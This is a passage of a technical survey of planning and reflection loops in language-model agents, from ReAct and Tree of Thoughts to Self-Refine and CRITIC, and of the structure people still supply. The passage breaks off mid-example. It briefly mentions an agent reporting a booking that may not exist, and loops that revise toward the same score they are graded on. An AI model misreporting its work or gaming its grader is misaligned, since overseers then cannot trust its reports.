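# Explicit Planning and Reflection Loops in Language-Model Agents: What Each Adds and What Humans Still Supply

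## What planning, reflection and human-supplied structure mean in an agent

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes an action, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next action. These agents fix software, search the web and handle customer requests. Since 2022 researchers have tried to make them more capable mainly by having them write a plan before acting, or criticise their own work and try again. The hope in both cases is that the agent will work out for itself what its builders used to specify, such as the order of the steps, the rules of the domain and the checks that show whether the job is done. Testing this requires being clear about what an agent consists of and which parts of it people wrote.

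### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program on its own. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex turns that text into actions. A program builds a prompt from the user's request, instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. If the model calls a tool, the program runs the command, adds the output (the observation) to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. The full record of actions and observations on one task is called a trajectory.

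The prompt grows with every step, but it must fit within the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can handle in one query, input and output together. When a long task approaches that limit, Codex replaces the older history with something shorter, as does Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, specific instructions from early in a session may be lost in this process, so Claude Code includes a project's standing rules in every request. A plan that the agent wrote at the start could also be lost.

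An agent's harness is everything around the model: the loop, the prompts, the tools, the memory, the checks and the stopping rules. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way, as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* instead uses "harness" only for the part that calls the model and stops it, and "scaffold" for the instructions and tools the model works from. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives the strictest definition, which requires four things at run time: a loop, a tool interface, management of what enters and leaves the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A step limit in the program's code meets that last condition, unlike a sentence in the prompt asking the model to stop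 after twenty steps. An evaluation harness, by contrast, is a program that runs agents on benchmark tasks and marks the results.

### ReAct, the baseline

Most later designs add something to ReAct, a loop that combines reasoning and acting (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* starts from an agent that picks each action *a*ₜ from a set *A* according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). The context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ) is the record of everything the agent has observed and done so far. *ReAct* then enlarges the set of actions to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L* is a thought. It doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the context, which the model uses to choose its next action.

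In one of their trajectories, the agent answers a question about the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building: what is the elevation range of the area that its eastern sector extends into?

1. A thought sets out the route: look up the orogeny, find the area, then find the area's elevation. The action is a Wikipedia search, which returns the start of the article and no mention of an eastern sector.
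2. A lookup of "eastern sector" on the same page gives the High Plains.
3. A search for "High Plains" returns an ambiguous entry covering two distinct regions.
4. A narrower search, for the High Plains in the United States, gives 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
5. The last action submits that range as the answer.

ReAct includes some planning and correction, since step 1 contains a plan and step 4 is a small correction. But it has no plan separate from the running stream of thoughts and no stage set aside for criticism.

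It also took a good deal of human work. Yao and colleagues wrote the trajectory above by hand, as one of six worked examples for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from several Wikipedia pages. They wrote three more for a fact-checking task and designed the three Wikipedia actions. For ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, they annotated three trajectories for each of six task types, with thoughts that show how to split a goal, keep track of subgoals and guess where an object is likely to be. In one game that the agent was failing, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then succeeded.

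PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, won 71% of 134 ALFWorld games with the best of six ReAct prompts, and 45% with the best prompt built from the same trajectories without the thoughts. On HotpotQA, including the thoughts raised the share of exactly correct answers only slightly, from 25.7% to 27.4%, and reasoning without tools did better than either, at 29.4%. Yao and colleagues attributed 47% of the ReAct failures they labelled by hand on HotpotQA to reasoning errors. These included a pattern specific to ReAct, in which the model gets stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

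The ALFWorld gain may come more from the examples than from the thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces performance on ALFWorld to the close similarity between the worked examples and the task at hand, and reports that changes as trivial as swapping in synonyms could disrupt it. If that is right, much of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the examples. The models in both studies are now old, but it is still hard to separate what a loop contributes from what its authors contribute.

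### Telling a plan from a reflection loop

An explicit plan is a set of future steps or subgoals that the agent writes down before carrying them out. The executor is the part of the agent that turns those steps into actions. In a reflection loop, a model criticises its own or another model's output or attempt, and a revision or a fresh attempt follows. Unlike planning, reflection needs an existing output or attempt to work on. The literature often does not separate the two. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats "plan reflection" as the second stage of planning, and Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe reflection as a way for agents to refine their plans before they act. The distinction matters because researchers can attribute an effect to a component only if their experiment can isolate it.

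If the third of an agent's five planned steps ends in an error, the agent may replan, which means changing the rest of its plan in light of what it has observed. It may also go back and rework what it produced in step three, which is a reflection loop. One failed test can trigger both in a single reply, so a study that switches off "reflection" may also switch off some replanning.

Criticizing a plan before anyone acts on it is a reflection loop applied to a plan. No step has run yet, so the environment has returned nothing, and the critic has only the text of the plan to go on unless people have provided a program that checks plans. Without such a program, this is unaided self-correction, which is revision with no outside feedback about correctness.

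Reasoning models are the hardest case. Developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may well contain a plan, an objection to it and a better plan. But Codex, as Bolin shows, receives the reasoning in encrypted form with a readable summary. The harness can return the reasoning to the model at the next query but cannot read it. An executor therefore cannot follow a plan hidden in the reasoning, and an experimenter cannot remove the plan and leave the rest, so hidden reasoning is neither an explicit plan nor a reflection loop, even when it serves the same purposes. Codex also has a tool called `update_plan`, and what the model writes with it is an explicit plan. If an experiment removes the explicit planning step from a reasoning model, the model can still plan in its hidden reasoning, so the experiment compares an agent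 that has both written and hidden planning with one that has only hidden planning.

Some authors also use "plan" for text that people wrote. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studies bug-fixing agents whose "plan" is a workflow in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. The steps are to navigate to the faulty code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. This workflow is the same for every bug, and it is human-supplied structure because the agents' builders wrote it.

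### What people supply

Human-supplied structure is anything task-specific that people build into an agent beyond the request itself. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a harness as determining what the model sees, which tools it may call, when validation runs and when execution may stop. Someone has to make each of these choices, and many of them are visible in mini-SWE-agent, a bug-fixing agent whose core loop is about a hundred lines of code and whose full prompt appears in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025). Others appear in Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

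| Kind | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | The order of the work | mini-SWE-agent's prompt: read the code, reproduce the bug, edit, rerun, try edge cases, submit |
| Domain rules | What the setting requires or forbids | Anthropic's sample support task: verify the customer's identity, refund at most $100 |
| Worked examples | What a good step looks like | The hand-written trajectories in ReAct |
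| Tools | What the agent can observe and change | Three Wikipedia actions in ReAct; a command line in mini-SWE-agent |
| Tests | Whether the result behaves correctly | A software project's test suite |
| Grading criteria | Quality that no test can settle | Anthropic's sample support task: was the resolution clearly explained? |
| Stopping rules | When the work ends | mini-SWE-agent's completion phrase, step limit and cost limit |

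Some of these constrain the agent more than others. Liu and colleagues call a workflow in a prompt "only advisory". In one of their trajectories, the agent goes straight from reading the code to patching it and submits without running any tests, and the patch fails. A cost limit, by contrast, ends the run whatever the model writes.

No single experiment can show whether planning or reflection removes the need for all this human-supplied structure, but the question breaks down into three that experiments can answer.

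An ablation, which removes one component and measures what changes, can show whether performance falls when people take the structure away. If performance doesn't fall, the model may still be using a workflow that came from people, because it can learn one in training. Liu and colleagues report that agents without a written plan fall back on workflows absorbed in training, which are often incomplete.

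*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes agents that write their own task-specific interfaces during a task, alongside the infrastructure that people designed. A fair test of whether a model can write the structure itself replaces a human-written piece with a model-written one and holds everything else fixed. The result can differ between kinds of structure, since a model that writes an adequate workflow may still write poor tests.

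The signal that an agent's work is right can come from the model's own judgement, the environment, a test, a person, or a gold label, which is the known correct answer that a benchmark has and real use lacks. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may report that it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects outputs, and it is sound if it never accepts a wrong one. Using a second model as the grader still requires people, because model graders need to be calibrated against human graders. An agent can do well without a human-written workflow and still depend entirely on a human-written test.

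### One bug, fixed three ways

Anthropic describes a session that begins with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a file that handles logins. In the three runs below, italics mark everything a person supplied.

The plain ReAct-style run starts with *the request*, *tools for reading files, editing them and running commands*, *the project's tests* and *a limit on the number of turns*. On the first turn, the agent runs the tests and sees three failures. On the second, it reads the login code and the test file. On the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, and all three pass. It then writes a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop. The model found the fault, wrote the patch and chose the order of work, though the request had already pointed it to the tests. A limit of two turns would have stopped the agent before the edit.

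Now suppose the same agent has to plan first. It gets everything from the plain run, plus *an instruction to write a plan before editing*, *a format for the plan* and *a rule for when to replan*. It writes four steps: run the tests, inspect the password check, correct it, rerun the tests. The second step shows that the password check is fine and that the fault lies in how the code handles expired sessions, so the agent rewrites step three. Claude Code's plan mode, where the agent explores and proposes without editing source files, may also add *a person's approval of the plan*. The model has put the order of work in writing, where a person or a program can inspect it, but it still needs the tests to check whether the patch is right.

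In the version that revises afterwards, the agent first makes a patch as in the plain run. A second query asks a model to criticise the patch, using *instructions for the critic*, *criteria for a good patch* and *a maximum number of rounds*. The criticism is that the patch repeats code from elsewhere in the file, so the agent revises it and reruns the tests. This step adds a judgement about quality that the tests could not give. People had to write more for this version, and for the one that planned first, than for the plain one.

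Without the tests, the three runs look more alike. If a user reports only that someone can log in with the password field left empty, the plain agent can write its own test, the planning agent can list "verify the fix" as its last step, and the critic can read the patch and approve it. Each of these checks depends on how the model interprets the report. If the model considers an empty password but misses a null one (no value at all, which a program may treat differently), all three runs can end with a confident message while the vulnerability remains. Anthropic's sample task for this vulnerability requires a test for each case, so someone had to think of the null one.

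## How agents that plan before acting work

Five of the best-known planning designs appeared in April and May 2023. They differ in what form the plan takes, what can change it and what carries it out. They ran on versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the scores below are outdated, but the mechanisms have lasted. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) still tested one executor that follows a fixed plan and another that replans as it goes.

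### Plan-and-Solve: asking for a plan in the prompt

The simplest design changes one sentence of a prompt. In 2022, people often added "Let's think step by step" to a question to get better answers. This makes the model write out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced that sentence with an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out.

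```
working = model(problem + "devise a plan, then carry it out step by step")
answer  = model(problem + working + "therefore, the answer is")
```

The model writes a plan and carries it out in response to a single query. Without tools or a separate executor, this setup is not yet an agent, but it gives a fairly clean measure of what asking for a plan adds.

Telling a model to plan first improved its accuracy slightly. On six sets of maths word problems, text-davinci-003 (a GPT-3 model) averaged 70.4% with "step by step" and 72.9% with the planning instruction. A longer prompt, which also told the model to extract the relevant numbers and calculate carefully, reached 76.7%, so the plan accounted for less than half of the total gain. Wang, Xu and colleagues also sorted the errors on 100 school maths problems. Answers with a missing step fell from 12 to 10 with the plan and to 7 with the longer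 prompt, while answers that misread the problem stayed at 26 or 27. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a plan helps a model avoid skipping steps and doesn't help when the model has misunderstood the question.

### ReWOO: a full plan with blanks for the results

ReAct queries the model again after every tool result. *ReWOO* ("reasoning without observation"; Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) instead has the model write every tool call in advance, with placeholders for the results.

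```
plan = planner(task)              # steps with tool calls and blanks #E1, #E2, ...
for each step i in plan:
    replace any earlier #E in the step with its result
    #E[i] = run the tool named in step i
answer = solver(task, plan, all results)
```

One sample plan answers a question about how many hours Rebecca worked, given that she, Thomas and Toby worked 157 hours in total. Thomas worked *x* hours, Toby worked ten fewer than twice that, and Rebecca worked eight fewer than Toby.

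```
#E1 = WolframAlpha[Solve x + (2x - 10) + ((2x - 10) - 8) = 157]
#E2 = LLM[What is x, given #E1]
#E3 = Calculator[(2 * #E2 - 10) - 8]
```

The third line is complete before any tool has found that *x* is 37. Once the program fills in that value, the calculator returns 56.

The main benefit is cost. Let *Q*, *C* and *S* be the lengths in tokens of the question, the instructions and the worked examples. A ReAct agent that takes *k* steps sends all three to the model *k* times, along with a growing record of thoughts, actions and observations (*T*, *A*, *O*). ReWOO queries its planner once and its solver once, and the solver also reads each step's plan *P* and result *E*:

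- ReAct: *k*(*Q* + *C* + *S*) + Σⱼ (*k* − *j*)(*T*ⱼ + *A*ⱼ + *O*ⱼ), for *j* from 1 to *k* − 1
- ReWOO: about 2*Q* + 2*C* + *S* + Σⱼ (*P*ⱼ + *E*ⱼ), for *j* from 1 to *k*

If the steps are of similar length, ReAct's total token use grows with the square of the number of steps, while ReWOO's grows linearly.

On 1,000 HotpotQA questions with gpt-3.5-turbo, ReWOO used about 2,000 tokens per question and ReAct about 9,800. Accuracy barely differed. A GPT-4 grader marked 42.4% of ReWOO's answers correct and 40.8% of ReAct's, but ReAct had more exact matches, at 32.2% to 30.4%. Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.4 points for ReWOO across six public benchmarks, though the scores in their results table give an average gain of 2.6. On TriviaQA, the same model scored 80.6% without tools, far better than with either design.

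A plan made in advance also protected the agent from some failures. When every tool returned "No evidence found", ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell to zero and ReWOO's fell to about 13%. ReWOO presumably still got some answers right because its solver could use what the model had learned in training. Of 100 failed ReAct runs, 18 had reached the token limit, often after alternating between two tools that didn't work, while none of ReWOO's failed runs had reached it. But ReWOO made other mistakes, such as planning to read a person's age from a Wikipedia result that turned out not to contain it.

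The design does not work for some tasks. Xu and colleagues give the example of an ALFWorld game in which the agent must put a vase in a safe. The planner isn't told which of about two dozen drawers, shelves and cabinets holds the vase, so it would have to plan a search of all of them.

### AdaPlanner: replanning when a check fails

*AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) lets an agent revise its plan based on what it observes. The model writes the plan as a Python function with one block of code per subgoal. Each block ends in an assertion, a line of code that halts the run if a stated condition is false.

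```
plan, start = model(task, allowed actions, examples), 1
repeat until the task is done or the limit is reached:
    run the plan from subgoal number `start`
    if an assertion fails:
        report = location, object held, last three interactions
        plan, start = model(task, old plan, report)
```

In one example, the agent has to put clean lettuce on a dining table. The initial plan has the agent clean the lettuce when it isn't at a sink. The check fails, the program reports where the agent is and what it is holding, and the model adds a trip to the sink to the plan. The new plan resumes at the third subgoal, so the agent doesn't have to find the lettuce again. When a step goes as expected and returns a sentence, the plan can also query the model to extract a detail from it, such as which lettuce the agent has found.

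With text-davinci-002, AdaPlanner completed 91.8% of 134 ALFWorld tasks, and ReAct completed 61.9%. Reflexion, in which an agent writes a critique of its failed attempt and then starts again, completed 88.1% with a mix of two models. With gpt-3.5-turbo, AdaPlanner completed 80.6%, Reflexion 53.0% and ReAct 47.8%.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from replanning. When Sun and colleagues replaced the code with plans in ordinary English, AdaPlanner's score with gpt-3.5-turbo fell from 81% to 46%, about the same as ReAct's. They credit the code format with making the model less likely to make things up. Code also lets the harness run and check the plan, which may matter just as much.

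### Tree of Thoughts: comparing several partial solutions

All the designs so far follow one plan at a time. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had the model propose several next steps, score each one and continue from the best. A "thought" is one step of a solution, and a "state" is the problem plus the thoughts so far.

```
kept = [the problem]
repeat for a fixed number of steps:
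    candidates = several next thoughts for every state in kept
    score every candidate with the model
    kept = the b highest-scoring candidates
answer = the best state, written out in full
```

Breadth-first search moves all the surviving candidates forward together. The crossword task used depth-first search, which follows the most promising line until the model judges it hopeless and then backs up.

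The best-known test of Tree of Thoughts is the Game of 24, in which a player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once. On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% with a chain of thought. Tree of Thoughts solved 45% when it kept one candidate per step and 74% when it kept five.

A single chain of thought is a weak baseline, since the search uses far more computation. Yao, Yu and colleagues also sampled 100 chains per puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any of them was right, which gave 49%. This rule is generous, because picking out the right chain requires an outside check. The search still did better on a comparable budget, at $0.74 per puzzle against $0.47 for the 100 chains. When the model revised one answer up to ten times, and was told each time that it was wrong, it solved only 27%.

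### One search by hand

This example uses the numbers 2, 8, 8 and 14 and keeps two candidates per step (*b* = 2). The first four proposals below come from a sample prompt in *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (2024). The scores are the correct ones, found by trying the combinations, whereas a model has to estimate them.

| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? | Score |
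|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 8, 10, 14 | No: 10 + 14 = 24, but the 8 is left over | Impossible |
| 8 ÷ 2 = 4 | 4, 8, 14 | Yes: (14 − 8) × 4 | Sure |
| 14 + 2 = 16 | 8, 8, 16 | No: 8 + 16 = 24, but an 8 is left over | Impossible |
| 2 × 8 = 16 | 8, 14, 16 | No: 8 + 16 = 24, but the 14 is left over | Impossible |
| 14 − 8 = 6 | 2, 6, 8 | Yes: 6 × 8 ÷ 2 | Sure |

The search keeps the two states marked "sure" and asks for next steps from each.

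| Kept state | Second step | Numbers left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 14 | 14 − 8 = 6 | 4, 6 | Sure |
| 4, 8, 14 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 12, 14 | Impossible |
| 2, 6, 8 | 6 × 8 = 48 | 2, 48 | Sure |
| 2, 6, 8 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 2, 2 | Impossible |

It again keeps two states. The third step reaches 24 from both, as 4 × 6 from one and 48 ÷ 2 from the other. In response to a final prompt, the model writes the first solution as a single equation, (8 ÷ 2) × (14 − 8) = 24.

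A model that writes a single chain and starts with 2 + 8 = 10 can no longer reach 24. In the original experiment, about 60% of GPT-4's chains had failed by the end of the first step. The search can also fail. Three of the five opening moves leave two numbers that add up to 24, and the scorer might wrongly mark those moves "sure". If two of them filled both places, the search would drop every state that leads to a solution. Keeping more candidates makes this less likely, which may partly explain why keeping five worked so much better than keeping one.

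Good proposals mattered more than good scoring in this game. When GPT-4 proposed steps and GPT-3.5 scored them, the success rate was 64%. Swapping the roles lowered it to 31%, and using GPT-3.5 for both lowered it to 19%. In the crosswords, scoring caused more trouble because GPT-4 sometimes mistook a rare word for a typo and abandoned a correct line.

Tree of Thoughts can abandon a line of reasoning without having to undo anything, because nothing has happened outside the model's text. An agent that sends emails or deletes files can't backtrack this way unless it first tries those actions in a simulator or a copy of the environment.

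A short program could also solve the Game of 24 almost instantly by trying every possible expression. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) puts the number of distinct expressions for four numbers at nearly 13,000. GPT-4 needed many queries per puzzle and still failed to solve a quarter of the puzzles.

### LLM+P: leaving the search to a planning program

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a classical planner instead of the language model to search for a plan. Classical planners, which researchers have worked on for decades, are programs that find a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. They need their input in a formal language, usually PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which divides a problem into two files. The domain file lists the possible actions, with the conditions each requires and its effects. The problem file lists the objects, the starting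 state and the goal.

```
problem_file = model(task in English, one worked example)
plan         = planner(domain_file, problem_file)   # no language model involved
answer       = model("translate into English", plan)
```

In one task, the agent must rearrange a stack of five blocks. GPT-4's own plan starts well, moving b5 to the table and b3 on top of it. Two steps later it puts b2 on b5, although b3 is already there. When GPT-4 only translates the task into PDDL and a planning program writes the plan, b2 goes on the table and every step works.

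Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. In Blocksworld, where the tasks are like the one above, LLM+P found the shortest possible plan for 90% of tasks. GPT-4 alone did so for 15%, or 30% counting plans that worked but were longer than necessary. Counting longer plans, LLM+P solved an average of 69% of tasks across the seven domains, and GPT-4 alone solved 17%. They also tried Tree of Thoughts, which solved at most 20% of tasks in any domain and mostly hit the 200-second time limit. GPT-4 ranked partial plans sensibly but often failed to notice that one had reached the goal.

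A classical planner guarantees a correct plan only for the problem described in its files. In Floortile, where robots paint patterns on tiles, LLM+P solved nothing because GPT-4's problem files left out facts such as which tiles were connected. The survey *Large Language Models for Planning* (2025) reports findings that language models are still significantly better at translating problems into planning languages than at planning. But translation is not a solved problem, and *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, which appeared in September 2026, compares models on this task.

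### What people supplied

In all five designs the model wrote a plan or part of one, but people had decided what a plan should look like and what it could refer to.

| Design | Written by the model | Supplied by people |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | The plan and the working | The wording of the prompt |
| ReWOO | The steps, the tool inputs, the answer | Up to six worked plans per benchmark; the tools and their descriptions |
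| AdaPlanner | The plan as code, and its revisions | One worked solution for each of six ALFWorld task types; the allowed actions; the contents of the status report |
| Tree of Thoughts | The candidate steps and their scores | The size of a thought; the proposing and scoring prompts; the number of steps and of candidates kept |
| LLM+P | The problem file | The domain file; one worked problem file; the planner |

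Without its one worked example, LLM+P solved no tasks in any domain. In the GPT-3.5 version of Tree of Thoughts, Yao, Yu and colleagues had to put three examples in the proposing prompt, compared with one for GPT-4. They also defined each thought in the Game of 24 as one equation, so the model never had to work out that the puzzle takes exactly three steps. They advise making a thought small enough for the model to produce varied options and big enough for it to judge whether each one is promising, and someone has to find that size for each new kind of task.

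The wording of Plan-and-Solve's single instruction affected its scores. The longer prompt's reported score of 46.0% on a set of algebra problems came from the best of three versions, and the other two scored 42.9% and 43.7%. That 3.1-point spread is larger than the 2.5 points that planning itself added on average.

People also contribute by choosing which tools not to give an agent. As Xu and colleagues gave ReWOO more tools on HotpotQA, its accuracy tended to fall. They looked at 20 questions that it answered correctly with two tools but wrongly with seven. In 17 of them, the model had misused a tool, for example by searching for a celebrity on Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses.

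AdaPlanner went furthest towards replacing human work. Starting from one worked solution to the simplest kind of ALFWorld task, it stored its own successful solutions and used them as examples for the other five kinds. This nearly doubled its success rate on ALFWorld. It kept a solution only if adding it to the prompt improved results, so it still relied on feedback from the environment to identify which attempts had succeeded.

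LLM+P's domain file is harder to replace, because it contains the rules that determine whether a plan is correct. *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) has the language model write its own description of the objects, states and rules, so a human engineer doesn't have to. But if a rule is wrong, the planner will produce a wrong plan and can't detect the error. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a shift in the opposite direction, towards systems in which developers specify the possible states and the transitions between them, and the model makes the local decisions.

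### The argument for planning

These designs share a rationale, which has three premises:

1. Long tasks need foresight, because early actions limit what is possible later.
2. An agent that chooses one step at a time is short-sighted.
3. A written plan supplies the missing foresight.

If all three are true, an agent that writes a plan first should do better on long tasks.

The first premise is true of many tasks but not all. In some, such as the search for the vase, exploring helps more than planning ahead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends ReAct for exploratory tasks in unknown environments and planning first for well-defined tasks with known tools. It also describes a hybrid that uses a high-level plan and runs a ReAct loop within each step.

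Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, make the most careful case for the second premise. They model a step-by-step agent as one that scores each available action *a* in state *s* with a function *û*(*s*, *a*) and picks the action with the highest score. If the agent scores *a* above *b* in some state, then for any reward *M*, however large, there is an environment in which it earns nothing and the best possible agent earns at least *M*. Such an environment only needs to put the reward behind *b* and nothing behind *a*. Keeping several candidates doesn't remove the problem if the agent uses the same scores to choose which ones to keep. Simulating even one step ahead removes it in some environments where every agent that relies on such scores earns nothing.

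The same pattern appeared in experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, which answered questions by moving through a network of linked facts. When it chose one step at a time, it often began with a link that looked relevant but led nowhere. When the researchers forced a correct first move, choosing step by step did as well as looking ahead, but every method failed after a forced bad move.

The proof covers the worst case and assumes nothing about how good the scores are. If an agent's scores already reflected the later consequences of each action, picking the highest-scoring action would be the right policy. A language model's scores may partly reflect them. The ReAct agent in the Colorado orogeny example worked one step at a time, but it laid out the whole route in its first thought. Researchers have to measure how short-sighted a given model is, and a result for an 8-billion-parameter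 model may not apply to a much stronger one.

The third premise looks weakest. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' experiments, simulating actions with the environment's true rules and comparing the outcomes helped. A model that writes a plan in one pass does neither. It produces the plan one token at a time, much as it would produce a next action, and it can make the same mistakes, as GPT-4 did when it put b2 on an occupied block. A plan gives an agent foresight only if the plan's author can predict what the actions will do. Writing a plan can still help in other ways, such as making the model less likely to skip a step or reducing the number of queries.

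The argument also depends on two assumptions that its supporters often leave unstated: that the plan is valid and that the agent follows it. A plan is valid if each step is possible when its turn comes and the last step reaches the goal. GPT-4's own plans were valid in at most 30% of the Blocksworld tasks. To test whether agents follow plans, Oota and colleagues gave plans to ReAct-style executors running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. On three of four benchmarks, the executors completed every step in order in only 12% to 45% of runs.

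The five designs differ in whether they ensure that the plan is valid and that the agent follows it. LLM+P guarantees a valid plan if its domain and problem files are correct. ReWOO and AdaPlanner use a program to run the plan, which ensures that the agent follows it. Plan-and-Solve ensures neither. Following a plan is only useful if the plan is good. In one ReWOO example, the plan relied on a Wikipedia result to include someone's age. The result didn't include it, but the program still ran the step that asked for the age.

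## How reflection loops work

Four of the best-known reflection loops appeared between March and May 2023, around the same time as the main planning designs. Their experiments mostly used the same generation of models, so their scores are outdated too.

"Reflection" covers three activities. A model may revise an answer before submitting it, which requires only a draft. It may retry a failed task from the beginning, which requires a task that can be restarted, such as a text game. Or it may apply lessons from old tasks to new ones, which requires the new tasks to resemble the old ones.

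### Revising a draft with one model: Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model write a draft, criticise it and revise it.

```
draft = model(writing prompt + task)
repeat up to 4 times:
    feedback = model(feedback prompt + task + draft)
    if the feedback contains a stop signal: leave the loop
    draft = model(revision prompt + task + all drafts and feedback so far)
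return draft
```

The feedback prompt includes worked examples for each kind of task, with feedback that points to particular words or lines and proposes a change. In one example, a function adds up the numbers from 1 to *N* one at a time. The feedback says the loop is slow and recommends the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2, which the revised function uses.

Another round of revision can also make a draft worse. When the model had to invent an acronym for a title, it scored its four successive attempts 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. The scores rose and fell because a gain in one quality came with a loss in another. For this task, the program kept the highest-scoring draft instead of the last one.

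With GPT-4, the results on seven tasks were:

| Task | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 | Preference of a judge |
| Reverse the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 | Preference of a judge |
| Invent an acronym | 30.4 | 56.0 | Preference of a judge |
| Make code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 | Share of variables with suitable names |
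| Write a sentence using 20 to 30 given words | 15.0 | 45.0 | Coverage of the words |
| Make code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 | Share of programs improved |
| Solve school maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 | Share of correct answers |

The gains were largest on tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste or where a first draft can easily leave something out, and they were almost zero in maths.

Some of the larger numbers should be read with caution. GPT-4 served as a judge, so it sometimes graded its own revisions. In blind comparisons, Madaan and colleagues also preferred the revised versions. For conversational replies, they chose the revised version 48% of the time and the other version 20% of the time, with no preference in the rest. But for acronyms, the judge's instructions listed the same four criteria that the model had used to score its drafts, such as ease of pronunciation, so the loop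 was revising towards the judge's criteria. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, also flag Self-Refine for using weak prompts for the first drafts, which would make any revision look better.

Two further experiments suggest that the criticism itself accounted for some of the improvement. In the first, human judges preferred ChatGPT's revised output even against four separate first drafts. In the second, Madaan and colleagues varied the feedback. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it revised without feedback.

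### Revising with evidence from tools: CRITIC and Self-Debug

A critic that sees only the draft has no new information to judge it by. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the critic gathers evidence before it assesses the draft.

```
answer = model(task)
repeat up to n times:
    evidence = tool(input based on the answer)
    critique = model(task, answer, evidence)
    if the critique finds no fault: return answer
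    answer = model(task, answer, critique)
return answer
```

Gou and colleagues chose the tool for each kind of task. For factual questions, they used a Google search that returned up to 400 characters from the top page. For maths, they used a Python interpreter that ran the model's program and returned the result or an error message. For toxic language, they used Perspective, a web service that scores text for insults, profanity and similar qualities. Their program turned the highest score into a sentence, such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult".

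gpt-3.5-turbo answered 500 questions from each of three sets with a chain of thought, then revised its answers up to three times. Its share of exactly correct answers rose from 51.8% to 62.0% on AmbigNQ, a set of ambiguous questions, from 32.7% to 40.3% on HotpotQA, and from 72.9% to 75.1% on TriviaQA. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it rose from 72.5% to 78.2%. But revision lowered text-davinci-003's score on SVAMP, another maths set, from 84.0% to 80.7%.

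In the question-answering tests, part of the gain may come from the search engine rather than criticism, since the model wrote its first answer without searching. Kamoi and colleagues call a comparison unfair if only the revision step can search, because a search could have improved the first answer too. ReAct is a better baseline because it searches before it answers. When gpt-3.5-turbo revised ReAct's answers with CRITIC, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 60.4% on AmbigNQ and from 63.7% to 75.5% on TriviaQA, but fell from 39.1% to 37.9% on HotpotQA. This is decent evidence that criticism adds something beyond access to a search engine, at least on some questions, although the revision step could also search again.

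The toxicity result has a different weakness. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 19.2% to 4.0%, but Perspective supplied both the criticism and the final score, so the model was revising its text to improve the score it would be graded on.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to code in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*. In each round of their method, Self-Debug, a model writes a program, examines the results of running it, explains the code in plain language and decides whether it does what the task requires. Programmers call the explaining step rubber duck debugging, because explaining code line by line to a toy duck often exposes the bug.

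In one worked example in the prompt, the question is which customers in a database of orders have both an "On Road" order and a "Shipped" order.

1. The first query joins the two conditions with OR. The explanation notes that this returns customers with either status, while the question requires both, so the query is wrong.
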